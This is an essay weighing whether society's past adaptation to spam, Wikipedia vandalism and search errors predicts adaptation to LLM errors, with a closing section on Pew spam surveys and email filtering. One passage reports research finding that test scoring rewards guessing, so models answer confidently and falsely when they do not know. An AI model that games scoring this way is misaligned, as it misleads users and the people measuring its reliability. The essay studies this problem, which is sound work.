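# Does past adaptation to spam, Wikipedia vandalism and search errors predict adaptation to AI errors?

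## What it means to adapt to an unreliable tool

People often answer worries about errors in artificial intelligence (AI) by saying "we coped before", meaning with the information tools of the past thirty years or so. Spam filled people's email, search engines sent them to worthless pages, and anyone could write nonsense into Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers edit. People kept using all of these tools, and few now worry much about them. Newer tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent answers. LLMs sometimes give false answers, and dishonest people can use them to deceive. Those who say "we coped before" expect society to deal with these problems much as it dealt with spam.

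Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a well-known version of this argument in a July 2023 blog post. He recalled that people had grown sceptical of scams in which a supposed Nigerian prince offers a fortune in return for a credit card number, and presumably they would develop the same instincts for AI-generated misinformation (Henshall, 2023, *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*). "We've done it before," Gates wrote of controlling the threats that come with new inventions, as quoted by the technology site Thurrott. Two months earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had told a US Senate subcommittee that people "adapt quite quickly". He said that photoshopped images fooled people for a while before they understood that a picture might be altered, and that AI would be like that "but on steroids" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*).

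Researchers at Project Information Literacy, an institute that studies how students look for information, recalled in Inside Higher Ed that many professors banned Wikipedia in its early years and librarians warned students off it. Even the harshest critics eventually accepted it, and some instructors now have students write articles for it. In a related academic paper, *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) call fears about AI and misinformation overblown.

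Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Email, search engines and Wikipedia were unreliable, and dishonest people abused them.
2. People adapted to those tools, and the harm fell.
3. LLMs are similar to those tools in the ways that matter for adaptation.
4. So people will adapt to the errors of LLMs.

The prediction that people will adapt to AI errors because they adapted to spam, Wikipedia vandalism and search errors is an argument from analogy. Its premises could all be true and its conclusion false, since similarity to past cases makes an outcome more probable without guaranteeing it. Few people dispute that the earlier tools were unreliable, but the claim that "people adapted" is vague. It could mean that readers learned to delete scam emails or that engineers stopped most of those emails from arriving. The strength of the argument also depends heavily on which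 past cases are included.

Most of the open disagreement is about how closely AI resembles earlier technologies. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, objected that the Photoshop comparison ignores ease and scale. A forger once had to buy and learn professional software, but can now get a fake political image by typing one sentence. At the Senate hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus warned that past performance is no guarantee of the future. He was talking about jobs, but the warning applies to any argument that predicts adaptation from past adaptation. The conclusion that people will adapt also doesn't specify how long it will take or how much harm will come first. It would be true if they adapted within two years after small losses, or within twenty after large ones.

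### How each tool goes wrong

A search engine ranks web pages by signs of relevance and quality, such as the words on a page and the links to it from other sites. These signs are at best loosely connected with truth. A page can be wrong and still rank high because many people link to it, and someone promoting a worthless page can fake the signs. Google's rules for website owners list the usual methods, which include buying links, generating pages in bulk to attract search traffic, and "cloaking", which means showing the search engine one page and visitors another, such as a page about travel destinations for the search engine and one about discount drugs for visitors.

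Wikipedia's weak point is that a reader can change most articles. The change usually appears at once and stays until somebody notices and undoes it. An honest editor who misremembers a fact can do the same damage as a vandal. In the early years, some instructors vandalised articles to show students how easy it was. Damage is also easy to undo, because the site keeps every earlier version of a page in a public history.

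Email differs from both in that it is working correctly even when it delivers spam. It delivers messages from strangers and friends alike, and the sender pays almost nothing. Suppose a message costs a hundredth of a cent to send and a fraudster makes $50 from each victim. One victim in 500,000 recipients then covers the cost of the mailing. If each of the others spends a second deleting the message, they lose about 139 hours in total. This is a cost asymmetry, a gap between the resources needed to produce an error and the resources someone else needs to find and remove it.

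An LLM composes each answer afresh, producing sentences that are plausible. These are mostly true where its training text contained a strong pattern, but may be false where it didn't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each looked like an ordinary date, so a reader could not tell from the answer itself that it was wrong.

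Their explanation has two parts. The first is the initial training, which fits the model to the patterns of a large body of text. They prove that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. A model's probabilities can be used to test whether a statement is valid, and the model's error rate when it generates statements is at least roughly twice the error rate of this test. Birthdays follow no rule, so the test does badly on them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this training.

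Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but the scoring of most tests hinders this by rewarding guesses. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. A model therefore scores best if it always gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising "I don't know".

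Other explanations suggest that AI errors are harder to fix. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that no LLM can match the truth on all possible inputs, which would leave society to manage and disclose errors it cannot eliminate. The result is weaker than it sounds because it concerns every conceivable input and gives no error rate for ordinary questions. It also counts any departure from the correct answer as an error, so "I don't know" would seem to be a failure too. The paper adds that training can cause errors by rewarding answers that human raters like, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. But it also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which a provider could in principle show to users.

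A false statement or invented source that an LLM accidentally presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make a tool mislead its users, or to use the tool to mislead people. The two can look identical to the reader. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes how Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that an LLM writes for search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Google did not intend to mislead anyone. If a company had planted the story to promote a product, the summary might have read the same, but it would have been manipulation.

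Spam is nearly all manipulation, so it is a better guide to how society might handle people who abuse LLMs than to how it might handle the mistakes LLMs make unprompted. Manipulators watch the defences and change tactics, but they also have to make money, can be deterred by the law, and often leave traces by repeating the same actions. A hallucination has no manipulator to deter or block, but hallucinations also do not change on purpose to get past a filter.

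### Who or what adapts

In this argument, adaptation means a lasting fall in the harm done by a tool's errors, caused by changes in users, tools, institutions or norms. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, which holds fixed which AI systems exist and how widely they spread, and counts only changes elsewhere in society that reduce the damage. Under that definition, a more truthful model would not be adaptation. The wider definition fits the claim that "we coped before" more naturally, because people who say society coped with bad search results are surely thinking partly of search companies' improvements to ranking.

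Most people think first of user learning, in which individuals get better at spotting or checking errors, as with the prince's emails. This depends on feedback, which means finding out soon after a decision whether the answer they relied on was correct. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to a shop that closed last year finds out within the hour, but someone who repeats a wrong date for a battle may never find out. Shao notes that without corrections, users tend to base their trust in AI on fluency (the ease and polish of a text), tone and apparent authority, and overlook accuracy. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, and so is a confident tone, because most wrong answers from LLMs sound as sure as most right ones, according to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026).

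Adaptation can also happen in the tool or at its provider. In filtering, a provider, a program or a group of volunteers removes errors before most users see them. Spam filters do this, and so does Google when it moves a page down the results or removes it. Users don't have to learn anything. The tool's design also matters, because it can make checking easier or harder. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, observe that source links in AI answers have become a kind of optional extra, whereas search engines existed to send people to the source.

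Institutions such as schools, courts, hospitals and newspapers can adapt by changing who checks what, and when. Organisations that neither make nor use the tool can adapt too. Fast Company Middle East described website owners who redirect visitors from web addresses that chatbots had made up. The visitors reach the right page, perhaps without noticing that the address was wrong.

Norms and law are the remaining place where adaptation can happen. One student told Project Information Literacy about a professor's rule that Wikipedia is "a great place to start, but a horrible place to end". A rule of thumb like that can spread through a university without anyone enacting it. Law works through penalties and duties. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of road safety, where pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and public campaigns, not only because pedestrians took more care.

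Norms can change without people adapting. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported Altman's view that society has already accepted a gradual move away from unaltered media. Imaging Resource's *Sam Altman, Former Open AI CEO Makes Many Furious* (2025) quotes him as saying in the same conversation that the threshold for what people consider real "will just keep moving". Harm may well fall if people respond by no longer treating a photograph as proof, but if fakes still deceive them and they merely stop minding, they have not reduced the harm.

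The best-known statements of the argument, unlike the slogan, give institutions a role alongside individuals. Gates credited governments, companies and individuals with containing earlier risks, and Altman told senators that dealing with AI persuasion would require responsible companies, regulation and public education.

### How to tell whether adaptation has worked

Adaptation to an unreliable tool can be measured in at least four ways. Exposure is how often users meet an error. Harm is the money, health or time they lose to errors, and the false beliefs they form. The burden of prevention is the work and inconvenience of keeping errors out, including the loss of genuine messages that a spam filter throws away. Justified trust is reliance that the tool's record supports. It is measured by calibration, which is how closely people's reliance on a source matches how often it is right. A person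 who accepts nine in ten answers from a tool that is right nine times in ten is well calibrated on average, but may still accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

These measures can move in different directions. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives a wrong dose in 10 answers out of 1,000. The nurses look up every dose and catch all ten mistakes, so no patient is harmed. An update then cuts the wrong answers to 2 in 1,000, reducing exposure by four fifths. But the nurses cannot tell which two answers are wrong, so to keep patients safe they still have to look up all 1,000, and neither the effort spent on prevention nor their trust has changed. If they decide that the chatbot is now good enough and stop checking, that effort disappears but two wrong doses reach patients, so harm increases even though the chatbot has improved.

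Harm can also fall while exposure stays the same. A bank that refunds fraud victims does not reduce the number of fraudulent emails, but it shifts part of the loss from the customer to itself. A statement that society "coped" with a tool is therefore incomplete without a measure of coping and an account of who bore the losses.

### When the past would be a good guide

Past adaptation predicts future adaptation if whatever reduced the harm before is available again and can work fast enough. A general record of human resourcefulness is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the harm was reduced.

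All Wikipedia readers see the same article, so one volunteer's repair helps everyone who reads it later, and the public history lets volunteers see what changed. An LLM typically writes its answer for one person in a private window, where no other user can correct it for the next reader. ChatGPT has nothing like Wikipedia's history and talk pages, as the Project Information Literacy researchers pointed out. Its provider can change the model for all users at once, but that depends on the company's ability and willingness to do so.

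Filtering against manipulation may carry over more easily. According to PPC Land (2026), Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results, without introducing new rules. An existing defence therefore formally covers AI answers, but a written policy is not evidence that Google catches much of the manipulation.

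The speed of adaptation matters because harm accumulates while people adapt and because the tool keeps changing. If users take three years to learn a warning sign and developers remove it within one, the users never catch up. Gates has become much less relaxed about the pace of AI. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) covers an August 2026 memo in which Gates argued that AI is advancing faster than governments and society are preparing for its consequences. In an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gates said that tackling the risks should be "the world's top priority". These warnings are mostly about jobs, cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, so they don't contradict what Gates wrote in 2023 about learning to distrust scams, but they cast doubt on the assumption that there will be time to learn. People have even less time when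 the LLM works as an agent, a system that takes actions such as sending messages or changing files, because it can act on a false answer before anyone has read it.

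## Three answers to the question

Researchers who write about AI and false information have given roughly three answers to whether people will adapt again. Some say yes, because people judge a claim mostly by who makes it and whether it fits what they already think, and AI changes neither habit. Others say the comparison with earlier tools fails, because no person is behind an LLM's false statement the way a fraudster is behind a scam email. A third group thinks society can adapt, but only if governments and other institutions build and fund defences. Few of these researchers set out to compare LLMs with spam, Wikipedia or search engines. Most were writing about elections, search engine design or cyberattacks, so their arguments only partly cover AI errors.

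### The optimists

*Misinformation reloaded?*, a 2023 paper by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, makes the fullest optimistic case. It responds to fears that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or sound, will increase the amount of misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader.

They argue that demand limits the amount of misinformation more than supply does. False stories were easy to make and find before LLMs existed, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of very active users consumes most of them, and these users look for them because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. More supply would matter only if these people could not already find enough, and nothing suggests that they can't. Conspiracy theories, for instance, are about equally easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular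 in more corrupt countries. Attention is also limited. AI does not give people more time to read, and a false article has no effect if nobody reads it.

Their answer on quality begins with Photoshop, which has let people make convincing fake pictures for decades, though forgers often don't bother to. Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings of real people, have given journalists and fact-checkers less trouble than crude edits and genuine pictures taken out of context. A better fake would also reach few people, since most get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, and those outlets can use AI to improve their own work. Citing earlier research by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, the paper estimates that misleading content is so rare that AI would have to raise its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content before misinformation gained the advantage.

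A made-up example shows where such a number comes from. Suppose someone reads 50 accurate news items for every misleading one. If AI makes each accurate item one percentage point more likely to be believed, the reader gains, on average, half a true belief for every 50 accurate items. Belief in the one misleading item would have to rise by 50 points to cancel that gain.

This way of counting treats all beliefs as equally important, although one false belief about a drug dose can do more harm than many true beliefs about football do good. It also assumes that misleading content mostly comes from separate, less popular sources, which people avoid by sticking to their usual ones. An LLM's errors appear in the same answers as its accurate statements, so its users cannot avoid them this way.

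The paper argues that the main expense of tailored messages is reaching people. An LLM can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost, but the sender still has to pay to show each voter the message. Voters may ignore it, and political advertising has small effects even on those who don't.

Simon, Altay and Mercier suspect that fears of this kind rest on a mistaken belief that people are gullible. Mercier had argued against that belief on evolutionary grounds in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). If listeners had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them, and human communication would have collapsed. It didn't, so listeners must have ways of protecting themselves. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh any reasons the speaker offers, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. If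 they find nothing to reassure them, they usually reject the claim. Mercier therefore thinks that people are more often too stubborn than too credulous, and that propaganda changes far fewer minds than most people think.

The theory explains why most people ignore Nigerian prince emails, but it gives less reason to expect them to catch an LLM's hallucinations. An LLM has nothing to gain when a user believes a wrong birthday, so looking for a motive won't expose the error. LLMs are also right about many things, which gives people a reason to trust them. And people tend to ask them about things they don't know, so they have little to compare the answer with. Someone could be as vigilant as Mercier says people are and still accept the error.

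The optimists appeal to institutions as well as individual psychology. They say that institutions such as the press have already adapted to photography and film, both of which people could always manipulate. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, one of their sources, makes this argument at length in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023). Habgood-Coote points out that people have faked photographs for most of the history of photography. Recordings became trustworthy largely because of social norms about how people make and use them, and these norms can survive a technology that makes faking easy. Habgood-Coote concludes that the problem is mainly social and that people have put too much hope in technical fixes, but not that deepfakes are harmless. If this history is right, it was mainly institutions that adapted to photography, which gives little support to Altman's account of Photoshop,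 in which ordinary viewers learned to spot fakes.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also place the alarm about AI in a long series of panics over new technologies. They cite the psychologist Amy Orben, whose *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes similar worries about novels, radio and smartphones. Many of the old worries look silly now, but that is weak evidence that the present one will too, because people who list past panics tend to leave out the warnings that proved right. Orben also argues that researchers start almost from scratch with each new technology, so useful policies arrive late. A society can go through that cycle many times without getting any faster at adapting.

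The 2024 elections came closer to testing the optimists' view. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence and concluded that people had overestimated AI's effect on the results. They cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the US Democratic Party, which found that most campaign teams used AI for low-stakes work such as drafting emails and social media posts. Simon and Altay also argue that people have always been able to lie, but have kept communication useful by telling each other who is reliable and punishing liars. Who shares a video therefore matters more than how good it looks. Shaky smartphone footage shared by the BBC will have more influence than a polished clip from an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

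They now assume, as the 2023 paper did not, that cheap production helps people who spread misinformation more than it helps reliable publishers, because publishers worry about their reputations and use AI cautiously. They still expect this to make little difference to elections, because so much depends on demand. They would worry about a flood of false content if people were very unsure whom to trust and had little control over what they saw. They admit that the evidence so far is thin in places.

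The 2024 evidence also partly reflects inexperience. According to the same Higher Ground Labs report, many campaign staff did not know how to do more with AI, and their inexperience offers less protection as they learn. The argument from reputation is stronger, but it assumes that AI content mostly reaches people from sources they have no special reason to trust. When people trust a chatbot as they trust the BBC, they are more likely to believe its errors.

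Simon, Altay and Mercier list a fourth fear, that LLMs will produce plausible falsehoods by accident, but expressly set it aside. They consider it beyond the scope of a short commentary and too dependent on which version of a tool someone uses, since GPT-4 already avoided many mistakes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made. They expect some tools to mislead people with poor online skills, and they trust publishers to keep most AI errors out of the news. Their only other comment is that they see no clear way for the mistakes of well-intentioned users to spread and become a serious risk to society.

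That is reasonable for rumours, which do their damage by spreading, but a wrong answer in a private chat can do harm without spreading. If a million people each receive different bad tax advice, the total loss could be large even if nobody passes it on. The best-argued optimistic paper is therefore strong on manipulation in the politics of rich democracies, where most of its evidence comes from, but offers little on hallucinations.

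### Errors without a liar

Critics of the comparison mostly worry about the accidental errors that the optimists set aside. Google researchers proposed replacing the list of search results with a language model that would answer questions as an expert would. Writing before ChatGPT existed, Shah and Bender (2022) objected in *Situating Search* that, besides an answer, people who search want to see what options exist, compare sources and work out what they should have asked.

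One of their examples is a person in the United States who wants the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse and does not know that the right number depends on the caller's insurer or hospital. A librarian would ask which one the caller uses. A search engine shows pages from several named health-care providers, so the searcher has a chance of noticing that the number depends on the provider. A language model might just give a number. In another example, a tenant asks who can help to prevent an eviction. The relevant web pages come from public agencies, charities and predatory companies, and an answer that blends them hides which information came from which source.

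The critics conclude that generated answers limit users in three ways. An answer sounds final, while a link encourages the user to look further. Blending sources hides how many views there are and who holds them. And a false answer can lead the user to a dead end that is hard to get out of. Their example of false finality, though, comes from ordinary search. In 2021 Google answered a question about the ugliest language in India with "Kannada", a language some 40 million people speak, as though the question had a correct answer. Search engines were thus already giving single, confident answers before LLMs did, and the two tools differ less than the critics suggest.

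This argument matters for adaptation because someone who compares five search results is practising how to judge sources, whether they mean to or not. Shah and Bender warn that a tool that removes such steps to save time may also weaken people's ability to find and check information. If they are right, people learn less about handling LLMs by using them than they did with search engines.

Other parts of *Situating Search* are out of date. The paper says that language models do no reasoning and get arithmetic right only when their training text supplies the answer, which is not true of current models. It also says that a chatbot would need advances worthy of science fiction to match the librarian in the nurse example, but chatbots can now ask which insurer someone has. Many also search the web and link to their sources. The point about comparison holds up better because it applies even when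 the answer is true. A real phone number, for example, is still useless to a caller whose insurer does not cover the service.

In *All-knowing machines are a fantasy*, a later article for general readers, Bender and Shah urged people to fight the instinct to trust a machine that sounds human. Even these critics, then, seem to think that users can learn to some extent. Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero click*, also does not say that the harm is inevitable, since on this account a different product design could avoid it. The harm comes when a company designs its product so that users cannot see where a claim came from, which cuts knowledge off from the communities of experts who produced it.

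More radically, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar knows or thinks they know the truth and tries to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, only what effect it has. Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the term to ChatGPT's output because the program is designed to produce text that sounds right. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world correctly and sometimes slips. In their view, the same process produces its true statements and its false ones.

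If the objection is right, users cannot spot an LLM's errors by looking for a motive. But a tool's indifference to the truth doesn't determine how often it is wrong. A thermometer is indifferent to the temperature, yet people rely on it because its readings are nearly always right. The philosophical label also fits poorly with evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. So the objection leaves open whether developers can make the errors rare.

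Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) are more worried about small errors than about spectacular ones. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* they introduce the term "careless speech" for answers that sound helpful and confident but contain subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They expect the harm to build up slowly in science, education and society's shared stock of facts. This would be very different from spam, which annoyed almost everyone with an email account and so gave email providers a good reason to build filters. If each careless answer is only slightly wrong, hardly anyone will notice or complain, and similar pressure to fix the problem may never develop.

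The three authors want the law to create that pressure. They find that existing European law imposes duties of truthfulness only in limited areas, and they propose a duty on LLM providers to bring their models closer to the truth through open and democratic processes. They therefore don't claim that adaptation is impossible. The argument's weak point is that a slow, thinly spread harm is very hard to measure, so it would be about equally hard to prove or disprove that shared knowledge was getting worse in this way.

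Shao asks whether existing defences still work when nobody intended the falsehood. Researchers designed fact-checking and accuracy reminders to counter misinformation from people. A hallucination often has no identifiable author and no agenda, so people may be less likely to challenge it. Users can also contribute to the error, because vague or contradictory questions make hallucinations more likely. Shao uses a Swiss cheese model, in which an error gets through when holes in the training data, the training process (which outsiders cannot inspect) and the later checks line up. Some people do not know they need to be on guard. In one survey Shao cites, 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% realised it.

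Shao cautions that experiments still need to test whether hallucinations persuade people better than human misinformation does. Some hallucination rates are also low. When researchers asked ChatGPT about scientific topics on which experts broadly agree, it invented only 0.6% of the references it gave.

The missing communicator may also matter less than Shao suggests. Wikipedia's volunteers correct honest mistakes as well as vandalism. Someone can also be held responsible for an error when nobody lied. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about its bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. A company that has to pay for such mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Liability works best when the customer discovers the error, can show the resulting loss, and knows whom to blame, as this traveller did.

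### Defences that someone has to pay for

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject both the view that AI will sweep existing institutions aside and the view that society should protect those institutions from change. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and eventually transform society, but think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit how fast this happens. They find the first view among many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, among some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. They think people who hold the second view are good at using regulation and professional rules to hold AI back, but treat those rules as though they should never change.

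The three researchers want to reform institutions so that they can cope. They favour many different defences against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had defined resilience, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Resilience includes steps taken before anything goes wrong, such as early warning systems, as well as repairs afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues similarly describe adaptation as a cycle that society has to carry out, and argue that society becomes more resilient by getting better at it.

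The 2025 essay uses fraudulent emails to explain why many defences have to lie outside the AI model. Someone planning a fraud may ask an LLM for a persuasive email, as an honest marketing department would. The model cannot tell the two requests apart because it cannot see the fraudster's plan. Incoming mail filters, browsers that block malicious websites and staff training can still stop the fraud. In their version of the "we coped before" argument, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these defences took decades of work to develop against human fraudsters, and they want people to strengthen them against fraudsters who use AI.

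In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the harm that can occur while society adapts. Their example is early computer worms, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine and caused billions of dollars of damage. Better software and quicker repairs eventually brought the problem under control, without any restriction on who could own a computer. In the meantime, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that government action could have reduced the harm in that period.

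They are not confident that governments will do better now. Resilience requires legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and help for the many organisations that have to protect themselves, and they call governments' record on this underwhelming. A ban or restriction is easier, since the US president can sometimes impose one alone. Markets will not fill the whole gap either. The 2025 essay counts AI literacy among the public goods that private companies are likely to underinvest in. A company that pays to teach people how to check AI answers also helps its rivals' customers.

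Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly calls for large, coordinated investment in the human and institutional side of AI, on the grounds that many public institutions were struggling before AI arrived. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), most of the experts who answered a survey wanted institutions to lead such an effort. This is good evidence of what many experts want, but it also suggests that the effort is not yet happening.

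The case for resilience is hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can credit the institutions if the harm falls and say that nobody built them if it doesn't. It is useful as a prediction only if they specify which institutions are needed and how soon. The cost is also a problem. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this leaves schools, hospitals and taxpayers to pay for a problem they did not create.

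Their examples are also mostly deliberate attacks. The argument for placing defences outside the model depends on the model being unable to see an attacker's intentions. A nurse who asks for a drug dose is hiding nothing, so the case for making the provider do much of the work is stronger for hallucinations than for fraud.

It is also somewhat uncertain how much time institutions will have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades, as those of electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners learned to lay out the buildings differently. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. This argument is good for productivity but weaker for harm. A patient can ask a chatbot about a rash without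 waiting for organisations to adopt AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note in the 2026 essay that an attacker does not have to wait either.

### Where the answers conflict

The three answers overlap more than they seem to. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that misinformation is rare in rich democracies thanks to the hard work of journalists, fact-checkers and experts, and they want to strengthen those institutions. That puts them close to Kapoor and colleagues, and the two groups differ mainly in how much they expect existing institutions to handle without a special effort.

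Much therefore depends on who did the earlier adapting. If it was mostly ordinary people, the optimists' prediction needs little help from institutions to come true, but if it was mostly engineers and volunteers, someone has to do and pay for the equivalent work on LLMs.

A second dispute is about whether spam, Wikipedia and search are typical cases or just the ones that went well. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media does, and companies and regulators have been slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media, so anyone who reasons from a single past success is assuming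 that AI will be more like transport.

The writers also make different assumptions about feedback. Simon and Altay rely on reputation to keep sources honest, so they assume that people find out who misled them. Shah and Bender describe a tool that hides the clues that might alert a user, and careless speech would be even harder to detect. If users rarely learn that an answer was wrong, a chatbot can keep a better reputation than it deserves.

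The optimists are right that people have limited attention and will never see most false content, which protects a newspaper reader from a large volume of AI text. But a journal editor has to deal with every submission, and a court clerk with every filing, so their limited attention makes that volume a problem.

Finally, nearly all of these arguments about false information depend on the assumption that a person reads the output before anything happens. Simon, Altay and Mercier state this assumption when they write that misinformation has no effect on the world until humans see it. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but agents can act on their output before a person reads it.

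## How email survived spam

In 2003 many people who worked with email feared that spam would destroy it. Junk had grown from about a tenth of all email in 1998 to nearly half. Orson Swindle, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, told Congress that spam was "about to kill the 'killer app' of the Internet" (Fallows, *Spam*, 2003). Email survived, and for most people spam shrank to a nuisance. Other networks fared worse, including Usenet, an older system of discussion groups, and the telephone, where robocalls are still common. But people who say "we coped before" usually have email in mind, so it matters how much of the coping email users did themselves.

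### What users learned

The best record of users' behaviour is a series of telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project. The 2003, 2005 and 2007 surveys each reached about 2,200 American adults. Fallows reported on the 2003 survey, which included 1,380 internet users. Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam* (2005) covers 1,421 internet users, and its *Spam 2007* (2007) covers 1,405 email users. The margin of error was about three percentage points each time. A February 2004 survey repeated some of the questions.

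| Share of users who said they | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had clicked on a link in spam | 33% | – | – | 23% |
| had ordered something from spam | 7% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| found spam a big problem | 25% | – | – | 18% |
| used email less because of spam | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| trusted email less because of spam | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |

Clicks fell by almost a third and orders by almost half, which could mean that users learned a good deal, but the clicking figures are hard to interpret. The question as reported has no time limit, so anyone who has clicked once should answer yes from then on. Unless people took the question to be about their recent habits, the fall must come from newcomers to email, from forgetting, or from a change in what people call spam. The 2003 report refers to links in unsolicited email and the 2007 report to links in spam, which is a narrower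 term.

The wording of survey questions also affected how bad people said spam was. In 2005, 52% of internet users called spam a big problem, about twice the share who had said in 2003 that it was a big problem for them personally. The 2005 question was worded differently, and interviewers also asked it about pop-up advertisements and viruses. In the earlier surveys, interviewers also asked whether spam made "being online" unpleasant, but in 2007 they asked whether it made "using email" unpleasant, so the drop from 71% to 63% in the share who said it did may mean little.

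In early 2005, halfway through the period, Pew Research Center found "little evidence" that users had learned to help themselves. The share who avoided posting their address on websites had fallen from 69% to 64%. About 13% said they had responded to an offer that turned out to be phony, compared with 12% in 2003. The share who had set up an unusual address that spammers' software would struggle to guess did rise, from 14% to 19%. Any large improvement in users' behaviour must have come later, when spam had already been a serious problem for several years.

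Most people also had little to learn about recognizing spam. In 2003, 63% said they knew spam as soon as they saw it, and 86% usually deleted it at once. Much of it was easy to recognize from subject lines in capitals with a row of exclamation marks. LLM errors are harder for users to spot because a wrong answer looks like a right one.

There is better evidence that filters were the main reason email survived spam. MessageLabs, a filtering company, reported that spam rose from 40% of all email in 2003 to 73% in 2004. Yet in early 2005 only 28% of people with a personal account said they were getting more spam than a year before, and 22% said they were getting less. Most of the extra spam was therefore not reaching inboxes. Pew Research Center offered better filters, more filters or more careful users as possible explanations, but according to its own figures, users had hardly become more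 careful.

Fallows's survey also allows a rough comparison between filtered and less filtered mail. About 40% of people with a work account got no spam there, compared with only 7% of people with a personal account. Many people have both, so skill at spotting spam is unlikely to explain the gap. Employers often ran filters, although people probably also gave their work address to fewer strangers.

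Loss of trust was the only measure that did not improve between 2003 and 2007. This may not be a failure, because people who have learned that strangers can lie by email should trust it less. The surveys did not compare people's trust with the honesty of the mail they received, so their results don't establish whether users trusted email the right amount or were just wary.

### How filtering works

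A message sent to a large email provider has to get past several kinds of filter. The one that takes the least computing runs before the provider reads the text. Every computer that connects to a mail server reveals its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, and the server checks this number against a blocklist of addresses that have sent spam. Yahoo rejected 80% of its incoming mail by blocklist, according to *The Economics of Spam* (2012) by Justin Rao and David Reiley, two economists who had worked there.

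Spammers responded by changing addresses. Some sent tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before it appeared on the lists, then moved to another. Others rented botnets, groups of home computers that criminals have secretly taken over. At least one supplier charged $3 per computer per month.

Sender authentication addresses a different weakness: anyone can type any address into the "from" line of an email. The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, or a key for checking a digital signature on each message. The receiving server can then check whether a message comes from the domain it names, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. When one such system, SenderID, first appeared, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because they could register their own domains and pass the check. Authentication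 is useful mainly because it lets email providers build up a reputation for each domain and makes it harder to impersonate a trusted sender.

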